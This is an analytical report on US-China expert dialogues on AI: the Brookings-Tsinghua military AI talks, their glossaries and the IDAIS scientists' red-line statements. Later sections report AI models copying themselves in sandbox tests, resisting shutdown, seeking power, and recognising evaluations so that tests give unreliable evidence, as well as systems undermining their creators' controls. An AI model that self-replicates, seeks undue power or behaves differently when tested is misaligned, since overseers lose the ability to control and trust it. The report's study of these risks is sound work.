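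A few members work for military institutions. The Chinese project lead in 2021 was Zhu Qichao of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V* (2021). Jackie Kerr of the Pentagon's National Defense University moderated a session in 2024. They are researchers, not policymakers, so "track two" is still a fair label, but it understates how close both militaries were to the talks.

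Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos on how they understood particular topics. Meserole thought the most useful ones dealt with failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong. If Americans believe that the Chinese don't understand these dangers, they will expect China to deploy unsafe systems quickly, and may cut corners to keep up. The memos showed each team that the other understood the dangers.

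A round usually lasts two days. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the programme for one in Bali in June 2024. The experts compared 23 terms, heard from Michael Sellitto of Anthropic and a Shanghai researcher about AI companies, and planned the next phase of their project. They also discussed the two governments' official talks, which had opened in Geneva a month earlier, and recommended more exchanges at the technical level.

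The Bali meeting also included a crisis simulation. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who designs the American exercises, started with short hypothetical cases because they stopped people from reciting prepared positions. In one kind, a weapon that uses AI fires by accident during a conventional war. She never says which country owns the weapon, and at some meetings Americans and Chinese play on the same team. The players have to work out how to keep the accident from leading to a larger war.

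Both teams write scenarios, and their choices showed Schneider which dangers each team feared most. But her method hides who owns the weapon, so the scenarios leave out whether the victim should believe that it fired by accident. In a real crisis, each government would know whose weapon had fired, and this would be the victim's hardest question.

Meserole also valued dinners and private conversations. The teams had met twice in person before the pandemic moved the talks online, and he thought already knowing each other helped them through the video meetings. Attendance has since grown from just over 20 people at the fifth round, in 2021, to more than 40 at the fourteenth, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026). Frank conversation is hard among 40 people, and small working groups on terms and scenarios have taken on some of the detailed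 work.

After a round, CISS usually posts a short notice with the date, the topics and some photographs. Members mostly keep private what they tell officials. CISS has an obvious route into government because it does research for several ministries, including the foreign ministry. The American team relies more on former officials who know their successors. The published accounts of the rounds do not describe any particular briefing, so outsiders cannot tell who actually passed on an idea.

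### Proposals on military AI

The leaders of the two teams jointly published the first results in two essays. Fu and Allen (2020) explained in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that the talks had focused on four questions. Should some targets or places be off limits to AI weapons? How can commanders keep attacks proportionate and humans in charge? Should armies avoid training weapons on certain kinds of data, or promise not to corrupt each other's data? And what should the two countries do to build international rules?

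The question about data is the least familiar. An attacker who tampers with a weapon's training data could make it mistake a hospital for a barracks. The army that owns the weapon might not find out until the weapon had killed civilians. A promise not to tamper with training data would protect people on both sides.

The teams agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law, including the principles of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (avoiding civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain). They also agreed on "appropriate human oversight or control" and on the need for more testing, since machine learning systems fail in ways their makers do not expect.

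These agreements are modest. Few governments would dispute that their weapons should comply with the law, and the word "appropriate" leaves open how much oversight a weapon needs. The Chinese team made a more specific proposal to grade weapons by five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Rules could then demand more from the people in charge of a weapon at each level. Fu thought a complete ban on AI weapons had little chance of worldwide support, and considered their spread "all but inevitable".

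More than three years later, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* listed the teams' points of agreement. It repeated those on international law and human oversight in nearly the same words. The main addition was that humans, not AI, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024.

Members of both teams later wrote a more detailed paper, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In it, Melanie Sisson, a Brookings researcher, divides an AI-powered crisis into four phases: a cause (such as a software fault), an action, its effects and the response. She considers three ways of deciding which causes to deal with first. Governments could multiply each event's probability by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which a type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the technology closest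 to deployment. The first method requires probabilities that no one can estimate well, the second covers only the scenarios people can foresee, and the third relies on forecasts that go out of date. Sisson admits that no method is clearly best, but doesn't want governments to use this as an excuse to wait.

Kahl's reply in the same paper contains the most practical proposals. The two militaries could notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and share safety lessons afterwards. They could agree on ways to confirm that a message on a crisis line is not an AI-generated fake. When their ships and aircraft meet in peacetime, a human would have to authorise any use of weapons. Kahl also suggested that each country promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications.

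Most of these measures concern behaviour and communication because these are easier to verify than limits on weapons. Kahl points out that an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a drone or satellite contains AI, and that the same software may run on civilian and military networks. A treaty limiting AI weapons would therefore need intrusive checks that neither country would welcome. But an unannounced exercise would be fairly easy to notice.

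The Chinese replies were more general, though Sun Chenghao of CISS proposed a log of AI errors and warned that a human who merely approves a machine's choices may have no real control. Xiao wrote mainly about rebuilding trust and about mutual suspicion, with American export controls as a leading example. The paper has no joint list of recommendations, and each contributor signed only their own part.

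### What each side means by an autonomous weapon

The teams found early on that neither could be sure what the other meant by basic terms. They took encouragement from the five recognised nuclear powers, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42. Each team wrote its own definitions, based on its government's documents where possible, because they feared that shared ones would be too vague to be useful. Each published its glossary in 2024, and in 2025 they added their definitions of nine more terms, most of them about risk.

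The table summarises two related entries from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is able to override it | An "unacceptable" one is lethal, has no human control during its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns beyond what humans can predict. An "acceptable" one always stays under human control |
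| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to ensure that an attack is lawful, and are trained to use a properly tested weapon | Humans confirm the critical steps, such as verifying the target, and approve the strike before it happens |

Suppose an army has a drone that circles over a battlefield, looks for enemy radars and attacks any that it finds. A trained operator decides to launch it, knowing what is in the area, and can call it back at any time. But the operator does not have to approve each strike.

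The American glossary counts this drone as an autonomous weapon because it selects and attacks targets by itself. Under the Chinese definition it is not an "unacceptable" one, because the operator can stop it and it does not learn during the mission. If the two governments announced a ban on autonomous weapons, Americans might think they had to scrap the drone, while the Chinese might think the ban covered almost nothing. Few armies would want a weapon with all five unacceptable traits, which include being impossible to switch off.

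The term "meaningful human control" would cause the opposite misunderstanding. The drone could pass the American test because a well-informed operator chose to launch it, but it would fail the Chinese test because nobody confirmed the radar as a target before the strike. A joint promise to keep meaningful human control over weapons could therefore restrict the drone more under the Chinese interpretation than under the American one.

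Some entries also have more official authority than others. The American definition of an autonomous weapon comes from a Pentagon directive, and the Chinese one from a paper that China submitted to United Nations talks in 2022. But both teams' entries for "meaningful human control" come from experts rather than governments. The American entry comes from two scholars, and the Chinese team notes that the phrase is not an official military term. The Pentagon's directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.

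Smaller differences could matter in other negotiations. The Chinese entry on transparency says that transparency must not harm national interests, a condition the American entry lacks. The American team defines existential risk as permanent harm to at least 20 per cent of humanity, or the immediate loss of half the world's infrastructure or livable environment. Many researchers reserve the term for extinction or near-extinction, so the glossary can prevent misunderstandings between Americans too.

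### From weapons to loss of control

Recent rounds have spent more time on risks that do not come from weapons. In Dubai, the experts discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and ran exercises on threats from non-state groups and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Three months later in Munich, they again discussed the terminology of loss of control and added biological security and alignment to the agenda.

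This is partly a response to better AI models, but it is also an easier subject. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun advises the two governments to build on the principles they have already accepted for military AI, and not to rush into detailed military talks. This is cautious advice after 14 rounds that began with military AI. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and suggests that unofficial dialogues could first work out which other strategic weapons need a rule like the one on nuclear launch decisions.

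The teams have also found some disagreements that do not follow national lines. At the 2025 webinar, Ryan Hass of Brookings said that his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical about artificial general intelligence. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member, did not believe that existing methods would lead to it. Dong Ting of CISS suggested that Chinese start-ups have to earn money quickly, which leaves them less time for speculative research. But Xiao added that Chinese experts were arguing fiercely among themselves, and that some scientists strongly expected such systems.

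When Hass and David Edelman spoke in Geneva in 2026, they had moved on to what the governments should discuss. Hass thought AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were the most pressing issue, and Edelman said that Chinese experts had also raised bioterrorism. According to Brookings, Edelman doubted that one international agency could deal with all the problems of AI, an idea he had heard repeatedly at the conference. He said his own dialogue could never claim better access than official talks, but he hoped it could contribute better ideas.

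### Other dialogues between China and the United States

The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, which handles unofficial diplomacy, runs an AI dialogue with more senior members and far fewer publications. At the dialogue's third meeting, held by video in February 2025, the Chinese side included a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, a senior vice-president of Baidu and the government adviser Xue Lan. Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's head of research and strategy, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, led the American side.

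Such people can call a minister or a chief executive. But the institute's announcement does not name any other American, referring only to "a rotating set of leaders". The talks covered current risks and proposed recommendations, but the announcement does not include any recommendations. The two sides agreed that AI governance was important and that they should keep talking. They may not have wanted to publish more, since a short private message to the right official could be more useful than a long report.

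The digital economy dialogue of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations publishes far more. Its October 2025 agreement lists all the delegates, 16 Chinese and eight American, and makes recommendations to both governments. On AI, it says neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. It also calls for official talks on safety testing, and suggests making the two countries' testing methods compatible instead of trying to agree on uniform standards.

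The delegates ran into a language problem. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, while Americans who talk about AI security usually have in mind weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. A Chinese and an American official could therefore sign a document on "AI security" and then work on different problems.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations also recommended a high-level dialogue on loss of control, in which leading laboratories and safety experts would meet without political pressure from either government. This is a good idea, but none of the 24 delegates worked for a company that builds frontier models, and it is hard to see how staff at Chinese laboratories could escape pressure from Beijing. The ban on cyberattacks has a different weakness, because a government can often deny responsibility for an attack. Some other proposals were commercial,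 including trials of Chinese robots in American factories.

The track 1.5 dialogue between the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society includes serving Chinese officials, so other participants can speak to them directly. However, it also covers trade and political relations, which leaves less time for AI. China Daily (2024) reported that participants at the second meeting, in June 2024, reached a consensus to "further deepen" cooperation on AI. When the dialogue met again in August 2026, MLex listed cooperation on AI among the subjects to explore. The public statements do not show what happened to the consensus between those meetings.

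Companies led two meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarises the Financial Times report that revealed them. Scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and Chinese state institutions to discuss the risks of AI and encourage spending on safety research. The organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand.

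The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, convened the meetings, and ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. One source told the Financial Times that no international safety standard was possible without agreement among "this group of actors". But while the Western developers could change how they tested their own models, the Chinese experts would have had to persuade companies that were not there. The meetings were useful for explaining risks, but less suited to agreeing on what laboratories would do.

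### Talks with Europeans

CISS runs a parallel dialogue with Europe. Its partner is the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva, which mediates in wars and has worked in China since 2008. The two organisations held four meetings in 2024 and 2025, and Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes what the experts discussed.

In one scenario, a military AI system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a hostile one. The participants blamed poor training data and the human tendency to trust a machine's advice. They also noticed that agencies and countries had no standard way to contact each other after such a mistake. A second scenario concerned AI weapons on land and who should answer for harm when software, operators and commanders all contributed to it.

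The experts recommended starting with technical problems such as bias and unreliable systems, and improving the exchange of information about incidents. They also wanted to slow down some AI-assisted decisions to give people time to think. Slowing decisions is sensible but difficult, because armies buy AI systems largely for their speed, and a commander who waits may lose to a faster opponent.

The European dialogue has two advantages. It is not a contest between the two leading AI powers, and the Chinese side can discuss military accidents without turning every case into a question about Taiwan or American chips. But Europeans have less influence over the companies that build the most capable models. According to the summary, the growing role of private companies weakens governments' control of AI. This problem is worse for Europe, whose governments would have to persuade foreign firms.

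The fifth meeting, held in Munich on 10 February 2026, dealt with the misuse of advanced AI by non-state groups. The experts compared open and closed models and discussed how to monitor and report incidents, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the 5th Round of "China-Europe Dialogue on AI* (2026). The fourteenth round with Brookings began in Munich the next day with the same topic on its agenda, so Chinese members could take a European argument straight to the Americans.

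The Geneva-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue developed its *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems* over two years of consultation that brought together Chinese, American and other experts. The draft code goes further than a glossary because it suggests restrictions that governments could adopt voluntarily.

The European Union supports a separate group on the law of cyberspace. EU Cyber Direct's *Sino-European Expert Working Group on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025) reports that the group's fifth annual meeting brought together European and Chinese legal experts in Suzhou in October 2025. The EU's security research institute helped to run it. The AI dialogue has no such official European partner, and its members recommended inviting people from defence and foreign ministries as observers. Observers would let European governments hear the results more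 directly, but they would also move the talks towards track 1.5 and might make the experts more careful.

### How closed talks fail

Many closed talks continue after they stop producing anything new. The list of agreements that Brookings published in 2024 had changed little since 2020, apart from the nuclear principle. Perhaps the experts needed those years to understand each other's reasons, or had agreed on the easy points at the start. The glossary and the later crisis proposals suggest that the dialogue progressed, but mostly by making its questions more precise.

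Dialogues run a greater risk of repetition when the same people attend several of them. Xiao helped found the talks with Brookings, opened the 2026 European meeting, and was one of the 16 Chinese delegates in the digital economy dialogue. She is a vice-dean of the institute behind Tsinghua's public forum. Her experience can help her prevent one group from repeating another's work, but a government that has already heard her views might learn more from a Chinese engineer who has never attended a dialogue.

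Political tension has slowed the talks more often than it has stopped them. Xiao said that every new round of sanctions made discussion harder, and Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* describes progress between 2019 and 2024 as halting. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams still held three rounds between October 2021 and February 2024, a period when direct talks between the US and Chinese militaries broke down. The track 1.5 dialogue had a longer gap, of more than two years, between its second and third meetings. Dialogues that depend on serving officials are probably easier to interrupt, because a government can tell its officials not to go.

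Unofficial experts may also lack the information the other side most wants. At the 2025 webinar, a journalist asked how the American and Chinese militaries' approaches to AI compared, and nobody volunteered to answer. Schneider explained that no one in the dialogue could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from China. A private meeting would have made the question less awkward, but it would not have given the Chinese academics authority to describe their army's plans.

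### The argument over secrecy

Participants' claims of success may be true, but the secrecy of the talks makes them difficult for sceptical officials or funders to check. Brookings claims the dialogue has helped to "puncture myths" about how each country uses AI in national security, but does not say which myths. Meserole believes the early memos helped to answer people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready, but the memos are private and he did not name anyone who changed their mind.

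Even the public documents can leave the outcome unclear. The Chinese interim report of April 2024 says that 25 terms had reached "joint interpretation", which sounds like agreement on their meaning, but Brookings wrote in the same month that the teams were not looking for shared definitions. Perhaps the Chinese phrase means only that both teams had explained the 25 terms to each other. Outsiders do not have the minutes that would settle the question.

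Members defend the secrecy by saying that the talks would not have worked in public. Meserole said that privacy in the first few years took pressure off the participants and helped them trust each other. A Chinese scholar who admits that a weapon might fail, or an American who says a Chinese proposal has merit, could face trouble at home if a newspaper printed the remark. Brookings adds that discretion helped the two governments move towards discussing these questions directly, since neither had to defend the experts' ideas.

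This is a strong argument for hiding who said what, but a weaker one for hiding everything else. The governments knew about the 2023 Geneva meetings and the public did not, so the secrecy protected the companies and their guests from the press. It also prevented other AI safety researchers from pointing out who was missing or what the group had overlooked.

The Brookings-Tsinghua teams keep their conversations private but publish some of the work, which is a reasonable compromise. At the fifth round, in 2021, some members asked to turn their research into public information so that more people would understand the risks of military AI. A published glossary lets outsiders criticise a definition without knowing who defended it in the meeting.

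The teams could probably release more. The first memos on failure modes date from the early rounds, and much of the technology they describe must now be out of date. With the writers' consent, the teams could publish these memos without names. Readers could then see what each side understood at the time and whether it had learned anything from the other.

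## Writing joint statements by scientists

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior computer scientists from China and the West meet privately with governance experts for a few days, then sign a public statement addressed to governments and AI developers. Five of these meetings took place between October 2023 and April 2026. The statements show the exact wording that people from both sides accepted.

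### Who meets and who signs

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series. Bengio and Yao, a Tsinghua dean, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang is a former president of Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. They held the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Their partners were Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the safety non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

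The Safe AI Forum now organises the series with local partners. The IDAIS website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, names the hosts but no funders. The technology news site Silicon UK mentions support from a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Funders can influence who is invited, so a group that asks AI developers for transparency could reasonably publish its own accounts.

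The website lists 19 signatories for Ditchley, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. Four of the Ditchley signatories worked at Chinese institutions, compared with 13 in Beijing and 15 in Shanghai. Those who joined in Beijing included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton; Fu Ying, who chaired the Chinese side of the talks with Brookings; the chief executive of Zhipu AI; and ByteDance's head of research. Nobody from a leading Western laboratory signed the Beijing statement, but Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

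Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed the joint statement in Venice in September 2024. He had therefore already endorsed the idea of red lines (AI behaviours or uses that signatories say must never be allowed) when he joined the safety panel at the Singapore forum three months later.

Scientists can also present their text in person at the meetings. In Beijing they spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the developer 01.AI, according to FAR AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In Venice they presented the statement to policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed it. An executive of Singapore's technology regulator signed as well, so the Venice meeting was arguably track 1.5, though no serving Chinese or American official signed.

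### How the demands changed

| Meeting | Main requests to governments | Main requests to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Register powerful models, monitor large data centres and require outside audits | Show that systems will not cross red lines; spend a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Register models and training runs; make access to world markets depend on meeting global standards | Show that systems will not cross five named red lines; spend a third of AI research budgets on safety |
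| Venice, September 2024 | Create an international body of safety authorities, plan for emergencies and fund research on verification | Submit a safety case before deploying models above set thresholds |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate | Test models before and after release; design systems to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Protect infrastructure, test models' cyber and biological abilities, and make DNA screening mandatory | Delay dangerous releases, verify users and filter hazardous biology out of training data |

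The Ditchley statement made the most drastic demand, calling for any AI system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately, along with every copy. It did not define the red lines, which were left to the later meeting in Beijing.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, recommends early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below these thresholds, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the model is safe. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. The signatories asked states to treat safety research as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

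The Shanghai meeting focused on deception. Earlier statements had mostly treated extreme risks as a future problem, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems "today already" had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, noted the greater urgency and described the proposed red lines as behavioural, meaning that they would forbid certain actions by AI systems. Several of the Beijing red lines are much stricter because they forbid a system from even having certain capabilities.

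The London meeting turned to the threat from terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. Its signatories expected such people to gain, within a year, some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination, and wanted a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, on when a model needs testing before release. They mentioned loss of control only as a later danger, for which the cyber threat should be a warning. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the full text.

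The timing helps explain the change of subject. Ten days before the London meeting, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). Misuse by criminals is also easier for two rival governments to discuss, since neither has to defend the criminals.

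The scientists used calmer language as they came to expect the dangers sooner. At Ditchley they feared an existential risk "in the coming decades", while in London they wrote about serious damage within a year but did not use the word "existential". Their funding requests also became less specific. The request for a third of research budgets became "a significant fraction" of global spending in Venice, and the London text contains no figure.

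### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a non-exhaustive list of five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The signatories wanted developers to carry the burden of proof and meet it through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

**Replication and improvement.** The first line rules out any system that could copy or upgrade itself without people's explicit approval and help, even if it never does so. This includes building a new system of similar or greater ability.

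Researchers can test self-copying in a sandbox. In ten trials at Fudan University, older open models from Meta and Alibaba made working copies of themselves 50 and 90 per cent of the time respectively, according to BGR, a technology news site. On a literal reading, both models had crossed the line against self-copying, and the title of the Fudan paper said so. But anyone can download and copy these models, so a copy that a model makes itself adds little danger unless it can also find a computer to run on and survive attempts to delete it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites newer tests of replication and resistance to shutdown. It treats the results as early evidence about separate abilities, which does not show that current systems could escape human control completely.

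Self-improvement is harder to judge because developers already use AI to build and oversee other AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's main AI standards body as seeing a trend towards "recursive self-improvement". As long as people approve each new model, a laboratory can argue that it has respected the line. The statement does not specify how much those people must understand for their approval to count.

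**Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". A system can breach this rule only by acting, for example by giving itself administrator rights that its task does not need. A tester can count such cases, but someone first has to decide what the task needed. Bengio and colleagues describe agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. An agent that pays its own running costs is harder to switch off, but if its owner set it up to do this, it is hard to call the increase in its power undue.

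The same report describes a slower danger, in which AI systems gradually gain economic and political influence because people keep handing decisions to them. The line would not cover this either, because no single action by any system would breach it.

**Weapons.** No AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Those treaties bind states, so a system would presumably violate them by helping people do what they forbid. The usual test is an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with an AI model and another attempts it without one. Researchers cannot ask either group to finish a weapon, so they use harmless substitutes or separate steps of the work.

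Controlled studies cited in the London statement found that frontier models helped people write virology procedures substantially better than internet access alone did. By mid-2025, models could also help non-experts with some laboratory steps. Bengio and colleagues add that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. These findings are worrying, but writing a procedure is only part of designing a weapon. Nobody has agreed how much help is "substantial" either, so two honest experts could read the same study and disagree about whether a model had crossed the line.

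**Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. Testers can measure this ability on a simulated network, though they have to estimate the losses. The evidence of a breach is stronger for this limit than for the others. In 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had misused its model for a largely automated set of attacks. Mythos Preview was considerably more capable, and Bengio and colleagues report that new models raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Finding flaws can also help defenders, and a person may still choose the target, but it is hard to argue that such systems are still safely within the limit.

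The Ditchley signatories would have demanded that Anthropic terminate the model, but the company limited access to it instead. The London signatories recommended much the same approach, with early access for trusted defenders so that they could repair software before a wider release. This was more realistic than asking a company to destroy a model that could also help defenders, but it meant accepting that such systems would exist.

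Under the line on deception, no system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. A tester can look for a model that behaves well when it recognises a test and badly when it does not, but a model good enough at this would pass. According to Bengio and colleagues, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested, and concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence about the model's real goals. This does not prove a breach, because a model can recognise a test without cheating on it, but it makes a good result on the other four lines less reassuring.

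All five lines have a related weakness. A test can show that a model has crossed a line, but finding no bad behaviour does not prove that the model is incapable of it. Bengio and colleagues say that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. Developers therefore cannot yet supply the proof that the Beijing signatories wanted.

The red lines also apply to AI systems without specifying which people would be responsible. If a user removes the safeguards from a downloaded model and it then attacks a bank, the developer, the user and the operator of the website that hosted the model might blame each other. In a paper on red lines against existential risk, Zeng, Guan and colleagues propose restricting both advanced AI systems and the people and organisations behind them. Yi Zeng had also signed the Beijing statement.

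Some signatories' institutions have tried to make red lines measurable. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework in July 2025 with warning levels and red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and several other dangers. A companion report tested 18 models against these thresholds. Institutions can do this work without an agreement between governments, and researchers elsewhere can criticise the thresholds.

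### Getting everyone to sign

The published accounts of IDAIS give little detail about drafting. In Beijing and Venice, the text came from the first day's discussions. In London, participants drafted and signed it over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The organisers probably circulated drafts beforehand, since thirty people could hardly write such a detailed statement from nothing in a day.

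Anyone who objects to one sentence can refuse to sign the whole text, so drafters have to remove or soften disputed sentences. The words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" let people with different thresholds accept the same wording. The Beijing text also combines measures against the spread of dangerous technology with "broad access to the benefits" of AI. The first would appeal to Americans worried about proliferation, and the second answers a common Chinese complaint about exclusion. This looks like a bargain, though the participants may have believed in both.

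The Beijing list does not mention autonomous weapons, mass surveillance or political censorship. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting in Athens, includes lethal autonomous weapons and human rights among its subjects for red lines, though it states that participants did not all agree on its specific proposals. A meeting report can include proposals that some participants reject, which a joint statement usually cannot do.

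Translation can create another difference. The English version of the London statement warns that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, but the official Chinese translation, probably by mistake, has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The definitions of "non-state actors" differ in a more important way. The English one covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, while the Chinese one covers people acting without a government's authorisation. A private hacking company under contract to a government could fit the English definition but not the Chinese one, and American and Chinese officials might argue about such companies.

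The statements are generally clearer about dangers than about enforcement, partly because the signatories know more about AI than about treaties. Enforcement also raises questions that could divide them, such as whether foreign inspectors may enter a Chinese laboratory or give binding orders to an American company. The Beijing statement proposed that an international audit decide which countries' rules were good enough for access to world markets, but did not say who would appoint the auditors. Two years later, the London statement called on the leading AI countries to build their own testing capacity. This is less ambitious, but a ministry could start on it without waiting for another government.

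### Asking for research instead of rules

Scientists can also agree on research priorities without agreeing on what to forbid. Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries in April 2025 to identify the most important questions in AI safety. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), leaves out AI policy and divides the research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

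Drafting was more open than at IDAIS. A planning committee that included Bengio, Russell, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin wrote a first version from existing research agendas and sent it to every participant. The committee then revised the text several times after written comments and discussion at the meeting. The glossary explains only how the document uses each term. The committee did not try to settle disputes over vocabulary or ask anyone else to adopt its definitions.

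The document also explains why competitors might share some of the work. Boeing and Airbus exchange information about aviation safety because an accident can frighten passengers away from both. Some AI safety research is similar because it gives a company or country little competitive advantage but helps prevent accidents that would harm everyone. This argument draws on work by Bucknall and colleagues on what rivals can safely share.

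Participants updated the agenda at a second meeting in May 2026. They added a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also wrote a separate report on managing AI agents, with ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The 2026 text describes itself as "not a policy document", although one section sorts the research by policy area.

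One of its priorities is to define "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control. The Beijing signatories had presented their red lines as rules for governments to enforce. Two years later, many of the same people treated defining such lines as an unsolved research problem. This described the science more accurately, but a government could use it as a reason to wait.

The modest aim attracted companies that IDAIS had mostly failed to recruit. A company can more easily let its staff call for better tests than for limits on its products. The 2026 contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. They all contributed as individuals, but this is still an unusual gathering of engineers from both sides. The 2025 list includes nobody from the large Chinese technology companies.

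Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to summarise the evidence on what AI can do and which risks it creates. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report makes no specific policy recommendations (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

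The commentary *Disappointed But Not Surprised* reports that China was among the backers of the second edition, but the United States declined to support it. Chinese backing is useful because it gives experts in both countries a common set of findings to refer to. The governments did not control the text, so this backing does not mean that Beijing accepts every finding. American scientists may accept the text even though their government declined to support it.

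### Cover for officials

The best argument for joint statements is that they make a proposal safer for an official to support. For example, if an official in a Chinese ministry wants developers to test models for hacking ability before release, colleagues may object that this is an American idea for slowing China down. The official can answer that Yao and Zhang, two of China's most respected computer scientists, have signed a text recommending it. An American official accused of supporting a Chinese idea for slowing the United States down can point to Russell's signature, and neither official has to trust the other government's account of the danger.

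A joint statement has to reach officials to work, and IDAIS has been good at arranging that. FAR AI reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing text, but FAR AI helped run the series, and guests at such a meeting are likely to be polite. After the Shanghai meeting, the scientists again presented their statement to senior officials and company executives. Around the same time, Hinton also met Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official accounts of Hinton's meetings mention AI safety in general terms but not which risks he raised.

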